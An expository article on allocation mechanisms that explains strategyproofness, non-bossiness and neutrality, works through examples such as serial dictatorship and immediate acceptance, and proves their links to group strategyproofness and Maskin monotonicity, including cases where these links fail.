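# Strategyproofness, non-bossiness and neutrality in allocation mechanisms

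## What do the three axioms require of an allocation mechanism?

An allocation mechanism is a procedure that turns people's reported preferences into a decision about who receives what. Universities use such procedures to assign dormitory rooms, and school districts use them to assign places at schools. In the simplest case, which economists call the house allocation problem, each person receives one indivisible object and no money is involved. If rooms had prices, the price could determine which of two students got a room they both wanted. Without prices, the decision depends only on the reports, and a student who understands the mechanism may see a reason to misreport their preferences.

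An axiom is a condition that a mechanism must meet at every possible set of reports. Strategyproofness means that no one ever gains by misreporting. Non-bossiness means that no one can change what others receive without changing what she receives herself. Neutrality means that the names of the objects do not matter. For any two of these axioms, many sensible mechanisms satisfy both, but Svensson (1999) proved in *Strategy-proof allocation of indivisible goods* that the only mechanisms satisfying all three are those in which agents choose one after another in a fixed order.

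### The model

There are $n \geq 2$ agents and a finite set $O$ of at least $n$ objects. An allocation gives each agent exactly one object, and no two agents get the same one. Each agent $i$ has a strict preference $R_i$, which ranks all the objects without ties. We write $x \mathrel{P_i} y$ if she ranks $x$ above $y$, and $x \mathrel{R_i} y$ if $x \mathrel{P_i} y$ or $x = y$. A profile $R = (R_1, \dots, R_n)$ lists one ranking for each agent. A mechanism $f$ selects one allocation $f(R)$ at every profile, and $f_i(R)$ is the object that agent $i$ gets. The axioms are about what happens when one agent changes her report, so we write $(R'_i, R_{-i})$ for the profile in which agent $i$ reports $R'_i$ and everyone else reports as before. *Breaking Ties among Equals* (Feng and Coreno, 2026) uses this setup, and most of the literature uses a very similar one.

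This definition doesn't require a mechanism to be reasonable. With three agents and three objects, each agent has six possible rankings, so there are 216 profiles, and a mechanism can pick any of six allocations at each one. That makes $6^{216}$ mechanisms, a number with 169 digits, and nearly all of them are senseless. The axioms rule out senseless mechanisms without requiring us to inspect each one.

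The most familiar mechanism is the serial dictatorship. Someone fixes an order of the agents in advance, perhaps by seniority. The first agent gets her favourite object, the next gets her favourite among those that remain, and so on down the order. If the order is $1, 2, \dots, n$, then

$$f_k(R) = \text{the } R_k\text{-best object in } O \setminus \{f_1(R), \dots, f_{k-1}(R)\}.$$

The name "serial dictatorship" sounds harsher than the mechanism is, since each agent dictates only her own assignment. Pycia and Ünver (2022), in *Outside options in neutral allocation of discrete resources*, trace serial dictatorships to a 1981 paper by Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein on economies with private goods. Svensson introduced them to house allocation in 1994.

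An allocation is Pareto efficient if no other allocation makes someone better off and no one worse off. It is non-wasteful if no one prefers an unassigned object to her own. Pareto efficiency implies non-wastefulness, because an agent who prefers an unassigned object could take it without making anyone worse off. The converse is false. When there are exactly as many objects as agents, every allocation is non-wasteful because nothing is left over, but an allocation in which two agents hold each other's favourites is not Pareto efficient. A mechanism has either property if its allocation has it at every profile, judged by the reported rankings.

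Serial dictatorships are Pareto efficient. The agent who picks first gets her favourite object, so any Pareto improvement must leave her with it. The second agent gets her favourite of the remaining objects, so the improvement must leave her with that object too, and the same reasoning applies to each later agent in turn.

Conversely, as Heo, Manjunath and Alva (2026) note in *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations*, every efficient allocation at a given profile results from some picking order. Suppose that no agent in an efficient allocation holds her favourite object. Each agent's favourite must then belong to someone else, since otherwise she could take it without making anyone else worse off. If each agent points to the holder of her favourite, the pointing must form a cycle because there are finitely many agents. Everyone in the cycle would gain by passing the objects around it,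 which contradicts efficiency. So at least one agent holds her favourite. Placing her first, removing her and her object, and repeating the argument gives the full order.

At each profile, a Pareto efficient mechanism therefore produces the same allocation as a serial dictatorship with some order. Efficient mechanisms differ in how that order changes with the reports, and the three axioms can be read as limits on this change.

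### The three definitions

A mechanism is strategyproof if for every profile $R$, every agent $i$ and every alternative report $R'_i$,

$$f_i(R) \mathrel{R_i} f_i(R'_i, R_{-i}).$$

Here $R_i$ stands for agent $i$'s true ranking. Whatever the others report, truthfully or not, the object she gets by telling the truth ranks at least as high in $R_i$ as anything she could get by lying. The condition only covers misreports by one agent at a time. Group strategyproofness is stronger because it also rules out gains from joint misreports. Heo and colleagues trace strategyproofness to work on voting by Duncan Black in 1948 and Robin Farquharson in 1956.

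Strategyproofness has an equivalent definition that is much easier to check. Agent $i$'s menu is the set of objects she could obtain by varying her reported ranking while the others' reports stay fixed. A mechanism is strategyproof exactly when every agent always gets the object on her menu that she ranks highest in her report. In a serial dictatorship, an agent's menu is whatever the earlier agents have left. Her report doesn't affect the menu, and the mechanism gives her the object she ranks highest on it, so she gains nothing by lying.

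Non-bossiness is also about a single agent changing her report. For every profile $R$, every agent $i$ and every $R'_i$,

$$f_i(R'_i, R_{-i}) = f_i(R) \quad \text{implies} \quad f(R'_i, R_{-i}) = f(R).$$

Non-bossiness requires that if an agent changes her report and still receives the same object, everyone else also receives the same object as before. She can still affect others by changing which object she receives. In a serial dictatorship, for example, the first agent affects everyone when she takes the best room. But if she changes her report and still takes the same room, the later agents face the same pool and make the same choices.

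Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein introduced non-bossiness in 1981, and the standard example of a rule that violates it comes from the same paper. Thomson (2014), in *Non-bossiness*, presents the example with three agents who share a stock of divisible goods. The rule divides agent 1's possible preferences into two classes and gives the entire stock to agent 2 or agent 3, depending on which class her report falls in. No one can gain by lying, because agent 1 always receives nothing and the other two have no influence, but agent 1's report alone determines who gets the stock. Thomson notes that this has little to do with bossiness in the ordinary sense, since agent 1 never gets anything and nothing in the model gives her any interest in what the others receive.

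With two agents and two objects, non-bossiness holds automatically, because an agent who keeps her object leaves only one object for the other. The examples below therefore have three or more agents.

Neutrality involves a change in all the reports at once. Let $\sigma$ be a renaming of the objects, that is, a permutation of $O$, and let $\sigma R$ be the profile in which every agent has replaced each object $x$ in her ranking by $\sigma(x)$. A mechanism is neutral if for every profile $R$, every renaming $\sigma$ and every agent $i$,

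$$f_i(\sigma R) = \sigma(f_i(R)).$$

Suppose a housing office swaps the number plates on rooms 101 and 102, and every student updates her ranking to match. Under a neutral mechanism, each student still gets the same physical room. Serial dictatorships are neutral because each student gets the remaining room she ranks highest, whatever its number. Heo and colleagues trace neutrality to Kenneth May's 1952 paper on majority voting, where it applied to the names of the alternatives on a ballot.

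When all agents report the same ranking, renaming the objects can turn their profile into any other unanimous profile. Neutrality therefore implies that if agent 2, for example, gets the second-ranked object at one unanimous profile, she gets the second-ranked object at all of them.

### Why the agents' names have to matter

Anonymity is the counterpart of neutrality for agents rather than objects. A mechanism is anonymous if renaming the agents renames them in the outcome and changes nothing else. Formally, let $\tau$ be a permutation of the agents and let $R^\tau$ be the profile in which agent $\tau(i)$ submits the ranking that agent $i$ submitted in $R$. Anonymity requires $f_{\tau(i)}(R^\tau) = f_i(R)$, so what an agent gets depends on the ranking she submits and the other rankings submitted, not on who she is.

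No deterministic mechanism in this model can satisfy anonymity, though it sounds at least as attractive as neutrality. If agents $i$ and $j$ report the same ranking, swapping their names leaves the profile $R$ unchanged, so anonymity would require $f_j(R) = f_i(R)$, which is impossible because two agents never receive the same object.

Deterministic mechanisms cannot satisfy even the weaker requirement that two agents with identical reports fare equally well. The two agents receive different objects, and their shared ranking has no ties, so they agree about which of them did better. As Feng and Coreno put it, no difference in their reports can account for the asymmetry. Every deterministic mechanism therefore contains a rule for breaking such ties, even if its designer never stated it. A lottery can treat the two agents equally by giving them identical chances, even though they end up with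 different objects.

How often does the problem arise? Feng and Coreno compute the share of profiles at which all reports are distinct. If $M = |O|!$ is the number of possible rankings, the share is

$$\frac{M(M-1)\cdots(M-n+1)}{M^n}.$$

With three agents and three objects this comes to $120/216$, so at least two agents report the same ranking in four out of nine profiles. With ten of each, only about one profile in 80,000 contains an identical pair. But this count weights all profiles equally, and people tend to agree about which rooms are good, so exact ties are probably much more common in practice than under equal weighting. Near-ties are even more common, and two agents who share only a first choice already create a conflict, since whoever misses out on it will envy the other.

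The model is therefore inherently asymmetric. A mechanism can disregard the names of the objects completely but has to use the names of the agents, and the question is how it uses them.

### Three efficient mechanisms that each fail one axiom

No two of the axioms imply the third, as simple examples show. *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency* (Babaioff and Manaker Morag, 2024) gives three for a setting with bundles of goods, and they carry over easily to one object each. One mechanism goes through the agents in a fixed order and gives each the remaining object she ranks last. It is neutral and non-bossy, but agents have a reason to lie. Another gives agent 1 her favourite object, agent 2 the object agent 1 ranks second, and so on down agent 1's list. This is strategyproof and neutral, but agent 1 can rearrange the others' objects however she likes without changing her own. A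 mechanism that ignores the reports and always selects the same allocation is strategyproof and non-bossy, but not neutral.

Pareto efficiency cannot replace any of the three axioms. The three mechanisms above don't show this because they are all inefficient, but each mechanism below is Pareto efficient and fails exactly one axiom.

#### Immediate acceptance

Immediate acceptance has a long history in school admissions. Tayfun Sönmez, who studied its use in the Boston public schools, writes in *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) that Boston was probably the first district to adopt it, which is why economists also call it the Boston mechanism. In the version in *Local Priority Mechanisms* (2023), each school has a capacity and its own priority order over students. Here each object has a capacity of one and all objects share the priority order $1, 2, 3$.

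In round one, every agent applies for her first choice, and each object goes to its highest-priority applicant. These assignments are final. In round two, every agent still without an object applies for her second choice. If that object is already taken, she waits for the next round; otherwise it goes to its highest-priority applicant. The rounds continue down the agents' rankings until everyone has an object.

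Suppose agents 1 and 2 truly rank $a, b, c$ and agent 3 truly ranks $b, a, c$. If all three report truthfully, agents 1 and 2 both apply for $a$ in round one, and agent 1 gets it. Agent 3 is the only one to apply for $b$ and gets it. Agent 2 applies for $b$ in round two, but it is already taken, so she gets $c$, her last choice, in round three. If agent 2 instead reports $b, a, c$, she and agent 3 both apply for $b$ in round one, and agent 2 gets it because she has higher priority.

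| Agent | True ranking | Object if all are honest | Object if agent 2 ranks $b$ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a, b, c$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| 2 | $a, b, c$ | $c$ | $b$ |
| 3 | $b, a, c$ | $b$ | $c$ |

Agent 2 prefers $b$ to $c$, so she gains by lying, and strategyproofness fails. In terms of menus, agent 2 could obtain either $b$ or $c$ given the others' reports, and she received $c$ when she reported truthfully. Her priority over agent 3 helps her only if she uses it in the round when agent 3 applies, but in that round she applied for $a$, which she had no chance of getting.

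A variant of the mechanism lets agents skip objects that are already taken instead of wasting a round on them. This would not have helped agent 2, who lost $b$ in round one. *Asymptotic welfare performance of Boston assignment algorithms* (2022) points out that the two variants coincide in that round. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance* (2026) describes immediate acceptance as manipulable in the field as well as in theory.

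The other properties do hold. For efficiency, note that agents served in round one have their first choices. An agent served in round two could improve only by getting her first choice, which an agent served in round one holds and would lose. The same reasoning applies in every later round. Neutrality holds because the procedure uses only positions in rankings and a priority order common to all objects. (If objects had different priority orders, as schools usually do, renaming them would make a difference.)

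Non-bossiness takes slightly more work to prove. Suppose agent $i$ gets object $x$ in round $k$, then changes her report by moving $x$ to the top. Her earlier applications had all failed, and a failed application changes nothing for anyone else, because the object was already taken or went to someone with higher priority who would have received it anyway. If $k > 1$, nobody applied for $x$ before round $k$, or it would not have been free. So she now gets $x$ in round one, and no one else's result changes. Any two reports that win her $x$ therefore lead to the same allocation, since each gives the same result as a report with $x$ on top. *Object Allocation via Immediate-Acceptance* (Doğan and Klaus, 2018) characterizes immediate acceptance mechanisms using consistency, a property stronger than non-bossiness.

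Immediate acceptance is attractive when agents report honestly. In the example, it gives two agents their first choice and one her last, while the serial dictatorship with order $1, 2, 3$ gives one agent her first choice, one her second and one her last. But once agent 2 lies, immediate acceptance produces the same allocation as that serial dictatorship, as the final column of the table shows. No agent can then do better by changing her report again, so the extra first choice lasts only as long as agent 2 does not notice that she can gain by lying.

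#### An order that depends on whether two reports match

The simplest way to build a bossy mechanism is to let one agent's report set the order of the others through a part that does not affect her own assignment. Feng and Coreno give an example in which agent 1 always picks first. Agent 2 picks next if agent 1 ranks object $x$ second; otherwise agent 3 does. Suppose agent 1 ranks $a, x, b$ while agents 2 and 3 both rank $b, x, a$. Agent 1 takes $a$, agent 2 takes $b$ and agent 3 is left with $x$. If agent 1 instead reports $a, b, x$, she still takes $a$, but agents 2 and 3 swap objects.

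That mechanism is bossy, but it also violates neutrality because it singles out $x$ by name. Under neutrality, the order cannot depend on agent 1's ranking alone, because renaming the objects can turn any ranking into any other. But it can depend on how one agent's ranking compares with another's. For example, with four agents, agents 1 and 2 could pick first, in that order. Agent 3 would then pick before agent 4 if agents 1 and 2 submitted the same ranking, and after agent 4 otherwise.

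Suppose there are four objects. Agents 1 and 2 both rank $a, b, c, d$, and agents 3 and 4 both rank $c, d, a, b$. Agent 1 takes $a$ and agent 2 takes $b$. Because agents 1 and 2 reported the same ranking, agent 3 picks next and takes $c$, which leaves $d$ for agent 4. Now suppose agent 1 reports $a, b, d, c$ instead. She still takes $a$, and agent 2 still takes $b$. But their rankings now differ, so agent 4 picks next and takes $c$, which leaves $d$ for agent 3. Agent 1 has changed what agents 3 and 4 receive by swapping her two lowest-ranked objects, whose order doesn't affect her own assignment.

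The mechanism is Pareto efficient because its result at every profile is that of some serial dictatorship. It is neutral because renaming the objects in all the reports does not change whether two rankings match. It is strategyproof because no agent's report affects her own menu. Agents 1 and 2 choose before the comparison of their rankings matters, and agents 3 and 4 cannot affect which of them picks first. The example uses four agents because, if the comparison determined when agent 2 herself picked, she might gain by faking a match or a mismatch. Feng and Coreno note that Svensson's 1999 paper already contains a mechanism that is efficient, strategyproof and neutral but bossy.

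#### An order that depends on a named object

The last mechanism needs only three agents. Agent 1 picks first. If she takes object $a$, agent 2 picks next and agent 3 last; otherwise, agent 3 picks before agent 2. Heo and colleagues use the same construction to show that neutrality does not follow from the other conditions they impose.

Suppose three agents all rank three objects $a, b, c$. Agent 1 takes $a$, agent 2 takes $b$ and agent 3 gets $c$. Now swap the names of $a$ and $b$, so that everyone's ranking becomes $b, a, c$. Under a neutral mechanism, agent 1 would get $b$, agent 2 would get $a$ and agent 3 would still get $c$. Instead, agent 1 takes $b$, so agent 3 picks next and takes $a$. The swap leaves agent 2 with $c$, her last choice, instead of her second choice.

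The mechanism is again efficient because some serial dictatorship produces its result at each profile. It is strategyproof because agent 1 can choose any object and neither of the other agents can affect her own place in the order. Agent 1 can change what the others receive only by taking a different object, since if two of her reports give her the same object, the next picker and the remaining objects are also the same. Similarly, if the second picker takes the same object under two reports, she leaves the same object for the last picker, who affects no one. The mechanism is therefore non-bossy, even though agent 1 has considerable influence over who picks next.

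Neutrality excludes such an arrangement even when there is a good reason for it, because the definition does not depend on why a mechanism singles an object out. For example, $a$ might be the only room without stairs, and agent 2 might get an early pick as compensation for losing it because she would have wanted it most.

The three failures correspond to different ways in which a picking order can respond to reports. Strategyproofness prevents an agent from improving her place in the order, or the pool she picks from, by misreporting her tastes. Non-bossiness prevents her from changing someone else's assignment by changing her report in a way that leaves her own assignment the same. She would gain nothing from that influence in this model, so the axiom does more to remove arbitrariness from other agents' assignments than to remove her temptation to misreport. Neutrality rules out favouritism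 based on the labels of objects. The three axioms still allow favouritism among agents, since a serial dictatorship satisfies all of them even if agent 1 picks first at every profile just because she is agent 1.

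## What does non-bossiness add to strategyproofness?

Under a strategyproof mechanism, the other agents' reports fix the menu of objects an agent can obtain, and she receives her favourite object on it. Otherwise she would gain by switching to a report that gets her that favourite. This condition concerns only her own object. Suppose there are four agents and four objects, and agent 1's menu contains all four. Six of her 24 rankings put $a$ first, and strategyproofness requires that all six give her $a$. But it allows each of the six to distribute the remaining objects among the other three agents in a different way. This happens under the mechanism that gives agent 1 her first choice, agent 2 the object agent 1 ranks second, and so on down agent 1's list.

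Non-bossiness removes this freedom by letting an agent's report change the others' assignments only if it also changes her own. Under a mechanism with both properties, each object on her menu comes with one fixed assignment for all the other agents.

### A misreport that helps someone else

Strategyproofness permits rules as extreme as Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein's, in which agent 1's report decides whether agent 2 or agent 3 receives the entire stock. Each agent's menu contains a single item, so she trivially receives the best item on it. Thomson objects that the rule is discontinuous, since a slight change in agent 1's preferences can move the entire stock between agents 2 and 3.

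Within the model, agent 1 has no reason to use this influence. But Thomson points out that in real allocation problems, the person who benefits from a misreport can often compensate the person who makes it. In the four-agent mechanism from the previous section, agent 3 picks before agent 4 only if agents 1 and 2 submit the same ranking. In the example there, agents 1 and 2 both rank $a, b, c, d$, so agent 3 picks third and takes $c$, which agent 4 also wanted most.

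Agent 4 could offer agent 2 twenty dollars to report $a, b, d, c$ instead. Agent 2 still receives $b$, but the first two rankings no longer match, so agent 4 picks third and takes $c$. Agent 2 is twenty dollars richer, agent 4 has her favourite object, and agent 3 is worse off. Thomson notes that such deals are particularly safe when the mechanism is strategyproof. Agent 4 reports truthfully, which is best for her whatever the others do, and agent 2 gets the same object whether or not she keeps her side of the bargain. The only risk is that agent 4 might not pay. (Agent 3 could respond by paying agent 1 to copy agent 2's new ranking, which would restore the match and win $c$ back.)

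Strategyproofness cannot rule out this deal because agent 2's own object never improves. Group strategyproofness does rule it out, because it requires that no group can jointly misreport so that at least one member gets a better object and none gets a worse one. Agents 2 and 4 can do this even without a payment.

### Maskin monotonicity

A third condition connects non-bossiness with group strategyproofness. Eric Maskin introduced it in the 1970s while studying implementation, the question of which outcomes a designer can bring about as equilibria of some game. For an object $x_i$ and a ranking $R_i$, let $L(x_i, R_i)$ be the set containing $x_i$ and every object ranked below it. A mechanism is Maskin monotonic if, whenever $f(R) = x$ and

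$$L(x_i, R_i) \subseteq L(x_i, R'_i) \quad \text{for every agent } i,$$

then $f(R') = x$ as well. If each agent's object still beats everything it used to beat, the allocation must stay the same.

For example, suppose an agent ranks $a, b, c, d$ and receives $b$. Monotonicity applies to any new report that keeps $b$ above $c$ and $d$. Eight of the 24 rankings do so, because $a$ can take any of the four positions and $c$ and $d$ can appear in either order.

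Two of the mechanisms in the previous section violate this condition, the first because it fails strategyproofness and the second because it fails non-bossiness. In the immediate acceptance example, agent 2 truthfully reports $a, b, c$ and receives $c$, her last choice. Monotonicity requires the same allocation when she switches to $b, a, c$, since no object ranked below $c$ in her first report, but she receives $b$. In the four-agent mechanism, agent 1 receives her top choice $a$ whether she reports $a, b, c, d$ or $a, b, d, c$. Monotonicity again requires the same allocation, but agents 3 and 4 exchange objects when she changes her report.

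### Three equivalent conditions

When preferences are strict and each agent receives one object, a mechanism is strategyproof and non-bossy if and only if it is Maskin monotonic, and if and only if it is group strategyproof. Feng and Coreno credit the equivalence with group strategyproofness to Pápai (2000), in *Strategyproof Assignment by Hierarchical Exchange*. Svensson had pointed out in 1999 that strategyproofness and non-bossiness imply monotonicity. Takamiya (2000), in *Coalition Strategy-Proofness and Monotonicity in Shapley–Scarf Housing Markets*, proved all the implications for markets in which each agent starts out owning one house, but his argument does not depend on who owns which house. The proof below shows that strategyproofness and non-bossiness imply monotonicity, that monotonicity implies group strategyproofness, and that group strategyproofness implies both strategyproofness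 and non-bossiness.

Let $f$ be a strategyproof and non-bossy mechanism with $f(R) = x$. Suppose agent $i$ changes her report to some $R'_i$ that still ranks $x_i$ above every object that $R_i$ ranks below it. Her menu depends only on the others' reports, so it stays the same, and $x_i$ is still her favourite object on it. By strategyproofness she receives $x_i$ again, and by non-bossiness everyone else keeps the same object too. The same argument applies as the remaining agents change their reports in this way one at a time, so the allocation remains $x$ and $f$ is Maskin monotonic.

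Next, suppose $f$ is Maskin monotonic but some group $S$ can gain by a joint misreport. Let $x$ be the allocation when the members report their true rankings $R_S$, and $y$ the allocation when they report $R'_S$, with everyone outside the group reporting $R_{-S}$ in both cases. No member prefers $x_i$ to $y_i$, and at least one strictly prefers $y_i$. For each member, take her true ranking and move $y_i$ to the top, leaving the rest in order. Call the result $R^*_i$. There are two ways to arrive at the profile $(R^*_S, R_{-S})$:

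- From the true profile, where the allocation is $x$. The only object that moved up past others is $y_i$, and it was already above $x_i$ or equal to it. So $x_i$ still beats everything it used to beat, and monotonicity gives $f(R^*_S, R_{-S}) = x$.
- From the misreported profile, where the allocation is $y$. Since $y_i$ is now at the top, it beats everything, and monotonicity gives $f(R^*_S, R_{-S}) = y$.

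Hence $x = y$, which contradicts the assumption that some member strictly gained.

Finally, suppose $f$ is group strategyproof. It is strategyproof because a single agent counts as a group. To see that it is also non-bossy, suppose agent $i$ could switch from $R_i$ to $R'_i$ and keep her own object while agent $j$'s object changed. Preferences are strict, so agent $j$ prefers one of her two objects. If she prefers the new one, the pair can gain when $R_i$ is agent $i$'s true ranking, because agent $i$ can report $R'_i$ and keep her object while agent $j$ gets a better one. If she prefers the old one, the pair can gain when $R'_i$ is agent $i$'s true ranking, because agent $i$ can report $R_i$. Both cases contradict group strategyproofness, so $f$ is non-bossy.

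The last step used only groups of one or two. *Local Priority Mechanisms* observes that, as a result, if no individual or pair can manipulate a mechanism, no larger group can either. This is convenient because pairs are the groups most likely to collude. Thomson argues that larger groups would find it harder to identify a profitable misreport, agree on it and trust one another to carry it out.

Takamiya's results also show that when agents receive separate objects, non-bossiness is what a strategyproof mechanism needs to be Maskin monotonic. A mechanism is strategyproof if and only if an agent's own object stays the same whenever that object keeps or improves its position in her ranking. Maskin monotonicity requires the whole allocation to stay the same. In voting, the two conditions are equivalent because everyone receives the same outcome, as Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite proved in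 1977 for voting rules over strict rankings. When agents receive separate objects, an agent may be able to change what others receive without changing her own object, and non-bossiness rules this out.

It also makes efficiency easier to achieve. Takamiya shows that a group strategyproof mechanism must be Pareto efficient if it is onto, meaning that it selects every allocation at some profile. If the allocation at some profile were inefficient, the mechanism would select a Pareto improvement at another profile, and the agents could gain by reporting that profile together. Without non-bossiness, a strategyproof and onto mechanism can be inefficient. For example, the mechanism that hands out objects in the order agent 1 ranks them is strategyproof and onto, but it ignores the other agents' preferences and can leave two of them holding each other's favourites.

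The proof doesn't require every allocation to be available. *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) states the same equivalence for mechanisms that must choose from a restricted set of allocations. A housing office that can't put two particular students on the same floor can therefore also rely on the equivalence.

### Weak and strong group strategyproofness

Some papers use a weaker condition, weak group strategyproofness, which requires only that no group can misreport so that every member strictly gains. It doesn't rule out manipulations that need a member who doesn't benefit, such as agent 2 in the side-payment example, so it doesn't imply non-bossiness.

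The mechanism based on agent 1's list, which Takamiya uses to separate the two conditions, is weakly group strategyproof. No group without agent 1 can change the allocation, and agent 1 can never strictly gain because she always gets her favourite. But she can rearrange her list to help agent 2 while still getting her favourite, so the mechanism is not strongly group strategyproof. The rule of Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein is weakly but not strongly group strategyproof for much the same reason, and so is the four-agent mechanism.

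Strategyproofness doesn't even imply the weak condition. Takamiya constructs a mechanism that splits the agents into two halves and uses each half's reports to determine what the other half receives. With four agents, agent 1 gets $a$ and agent 2 gets $b$, but they swap if agent 3 ranks $b$ above $a$ and agent 4 ranks $a$ above $b$. Agent 3 gets $c$ and agent 4 gets $d$, but they swap if agent 1 ranks $d$ above $c$ and agent 2 ranks $c$ above $d$. No one's report affects her own object, so no one can gain by misreporting alone. But suppose all four would benefit from the swaps, and their honest reports trigger neither. If each half misreports to trigger the other half's swap, all four strictly gain.

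Even the strong form of group strategyproofness doesn't rule out deals involving payments, because it is defined only in terms of the objects agents receive. Under a serial dictatorship, agent 2 might pay agent 1 to pass over a room that both of them want. Agent 1 gets a worse room, so this isn't a successful manipulation under group strategyproofness, even though the payment may more than make up for the loss. Thomson describes a stronger property, Schummer's bribe-proofness, that also excludes such deals.

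### Where the equivalence fails

#### Ties in preferences

When agents may be indifferent between objects, a mechanism can be strategyproof and non-bossy without being group strategyproof. One example is a serial dictatorship with two agents and two objects that breaks ties alphabetically. Agent 1 picks first and is indifferent between $a$ and $b$, while agent 2 prefers $a$. The mechanism gives $a$ to agent 1 and $b$ to agent 2. If agent 1 instead claims to prefer $b$, she gets $b$, which is just as good for her, and agent 2 gets $a$. The mechanism is therefore not group strategyproof, although it is strategyproof and, with two agents and two objects, automatically non-bossy.

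Non-bossiness doesn't apply to agent 1's misreport because her object changed, even though her welfare did not. The first step of the proof also fails because a menu can now contain two favourites. If agent 1 first reports that she prefers $b$, she receives $b$. If she then reports a tie, $b$ still ranks at least as high as everything else, but the alphabetical rule gives her $a$. Takamiya makes the same point with a housing market that breaks ties by the houses' index numbers.

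The converse fails as well. In another of Takamiya's examples, agent 3 always keeps her own house, but when agents 1 and 2 are both indifferent between their two houses, her report determines who gets which house. This makes the mechanism bossy, but no group can exploit it, because her report affects only agents who are indifferent between the outcomes. With ties allowed, Maskin monotonicity still implies the other two conditions, but neither of them implies monotonicity, and neither implies the other.

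#### Several goods for each agent

Thomson lists several models in which strategyproofness and non-bossiness do not together imply group strategyproofness. In two of them, agents exchange privately owned goods. Each agent may own several objects in the first model and owns one object of every type in the second.

This can happen with two agents who each own a flat and a parking space. Their preferences are separable, meaning that an agent's ranking of flats doesn't depend on which parking space she has, and vice versa. The mechanism runs a separate exchange for each type of good and makes a swap only if both agents want it. Agent 1 prefers agent 2's flat but her own parking space, and she cares more about the flat. Agent 2 prefers her own flat but agent 1's parking space, and she cares more about the parking space. Neither swap takes place, because agent 2 objects to swapping flats and agent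 1 objects to swapping parking spaces.

Each agent would rather swap both her flat and her parking space than keep them. If agent 1 pretends to want the other parking space and agent 2 pretends to want the other flat, both swaps happen and both agents strictly gain. So even weak group strategyproofness fails. Neither agent can gain by lying alone, because her lie can only cause a swap she doesn't want.

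*Efficiency in Multiple-Type Housing Markets* (2023) confirms that strategyproofness and non-bossiness still imply monotonicity with several types of goods, including when preferences are separable. What fails is the step from monotonicity to groups. Write $h_1, h_2$ for the flats and $s_1, s_2$ for the parking spaces, so that agent 1's true ranking is

$$(h_2, s_1),\; (h_2, s_2),\; (h_1, s_1),\; (h_1, s_2).$$

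She gets $(h_1, s_1)$ by honesty and $(h_2, s_2)$ by the joint lie. The proof would move $(h_2, s_2)$ to the top, above $(h_2, s_1)$. But a separable ranking that puts $s_2$ above $s_1$ with one flat must do so with the other, so $(h_1, s_2)$ would have to rise above $(h_1, s_1)$. Monotonicity would then no longer apply, because her honest bundle would rank below a bundle it used to rank above.

With strict preferences, the full equivalence can therefore fail only when agents cannot report some rankings of bundles. Takamiya (2003) proved in *On strategy-proofness and essentially single-valued cores* that group strategyproofness and Maskin monotonicity remain equivalent with any number of goods per agent, provided that agents can report every strict ranking of the bundles they might receive. The menu argument also carries over to bundles, so the full equivalence holds on that domain.

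According to Thomson's survey, strategyproofness and non-bossiness still imply group strategyproofness when agents divide a common stock of objects and always prefer a bundle to any smaller bundle contained in it. But the implication fails for some rules that divide several divisible goods one good at a time.

#### Identical houses

*On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* (Klaus, 2026) studies markets in which some houses are of the same type, like identical rooms in a dormitory. Every agent is indifferent between houses of the same type and strictly ranks the types. These ties are milder than the ones above because all agents share them. If agent 1 is indifferent between $a$ and $b$, so is agent 2, and agent 2 therefore gains nothing when agent 1 switches from one to the other.

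The equivalence still fails because a mechanism's outcome can depend on which of two identical houses an agent holds. In Klaus's example, agents 1 and 2 own houses $h_1$ and $h_2$ of type $a$, and agent 3 owns house $h_3$ of type $b$. Everyone keeps her own house unless agent 1 reports preferring type $b$ and agent 3 reports preferring type $a$. In that case, agents 1 and 3 swap if agent 2 prefers type $a$. If agent 2 prefers type $b$, agent 1 gets $h_2$, agent 2 gets $h_3$ and agent 3 gets $h_1$.

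| Agent | Truly prefers | House if all are honest | House if agent 1 claims to prefer type $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | type $a$ | $h_1$ (type $a$) | $h_2$ (type $a$) |
| 2 | type $b$ | $h_2$ (type $a$) | $h_3$ (type $b$) |
| 3 | type $a$ | $h_3$ (type $b$) | $h_1$ (type $a$) |

The mechanism is strategyproof, and it is non-bossy because an agent's report cannot change the allocation without changing her own house. But when agent 1 lies, she moves from one house to an identical one and agents 2 and 3 both get the type they want, so the mechanism is not group strategyproof.

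A second example shows the opposite failure. Everyone keeps her own house, except that agents 1 and 2, whose houses are identical, swap them whenever agent 3 prefers type $a$. No report affects anyone's welfare, so no group can gain. The mechanism is still bossy, because agent 3 can change which houses the others hold without changing her own.

Klaus proves that the equivalence holds again if non-bossiness is defined by welfare instead of houses. A mechanism is welfare non-bossy if no agent can change anyone else's welfare by changing her report without also changing her own welfare. The first example violates this condition and the second satisfies it. With identical houses, a mechanism is group strategyproof if and only if it is strategyproof and welfare non-bossy.

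The proof follows the earlier one, with types in place of objects. A group member who doesn't lose from a joint misreport gets either the same type as before or one she strictly prefers. She can therefore report the new type first and the old type second, and the comparison from both sides still holds. The converse relies on the ties being the same in every report. An agent who is indifferent between two houses under her true ranking is also indifferent between them under any ranking she might submit, so a pair that includes her can exploit her influence in either direction. If ties varied from agent to agent, she might be indifferent under one ranking and have a strict preference under the other. Klaus notes a parallel result by Pycia and Ünver, who use a welfare version of non-bossiness on rich domains that allow indifferences.

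## Is non-bossiness worth requiring?

Most authors who impose non-bossiness treat it as self-evidently desirable. Thomson (working paper 2014, published 2016) examined their reasons and concluded that nearly all of them support some other, usually stronger, property. If a mechanism has the stronger property, he argues, authors should state this in their theorems about the mechanism. If no acceptable mechanism has it, requiring non-bossiness instead may exclude good mechanisms while doing little to achieve the original goal.

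### Collusion and bribes

The usual strategic argument for non-bossiness is that bossy mechanisms allow side deals, like the one in which agent 4 pays agent 2 to reorder two objects at the bottom of her ranking. Thomson replies that two people willing to make this deal would also consider misreporting together. A designer worried about such deals should therefore require pairwise strategyproofness, which is group strategyproofness for groups of at most two. When preferences are strict and each agent receives one object, this is equivalent to strategyproofness and non-bossiness together, so Thomson's objection has little force. It has more force in the exchange of flats and parking spaces, where a pair can manipulate a mechanism that is both strategyproof and non-bossy.

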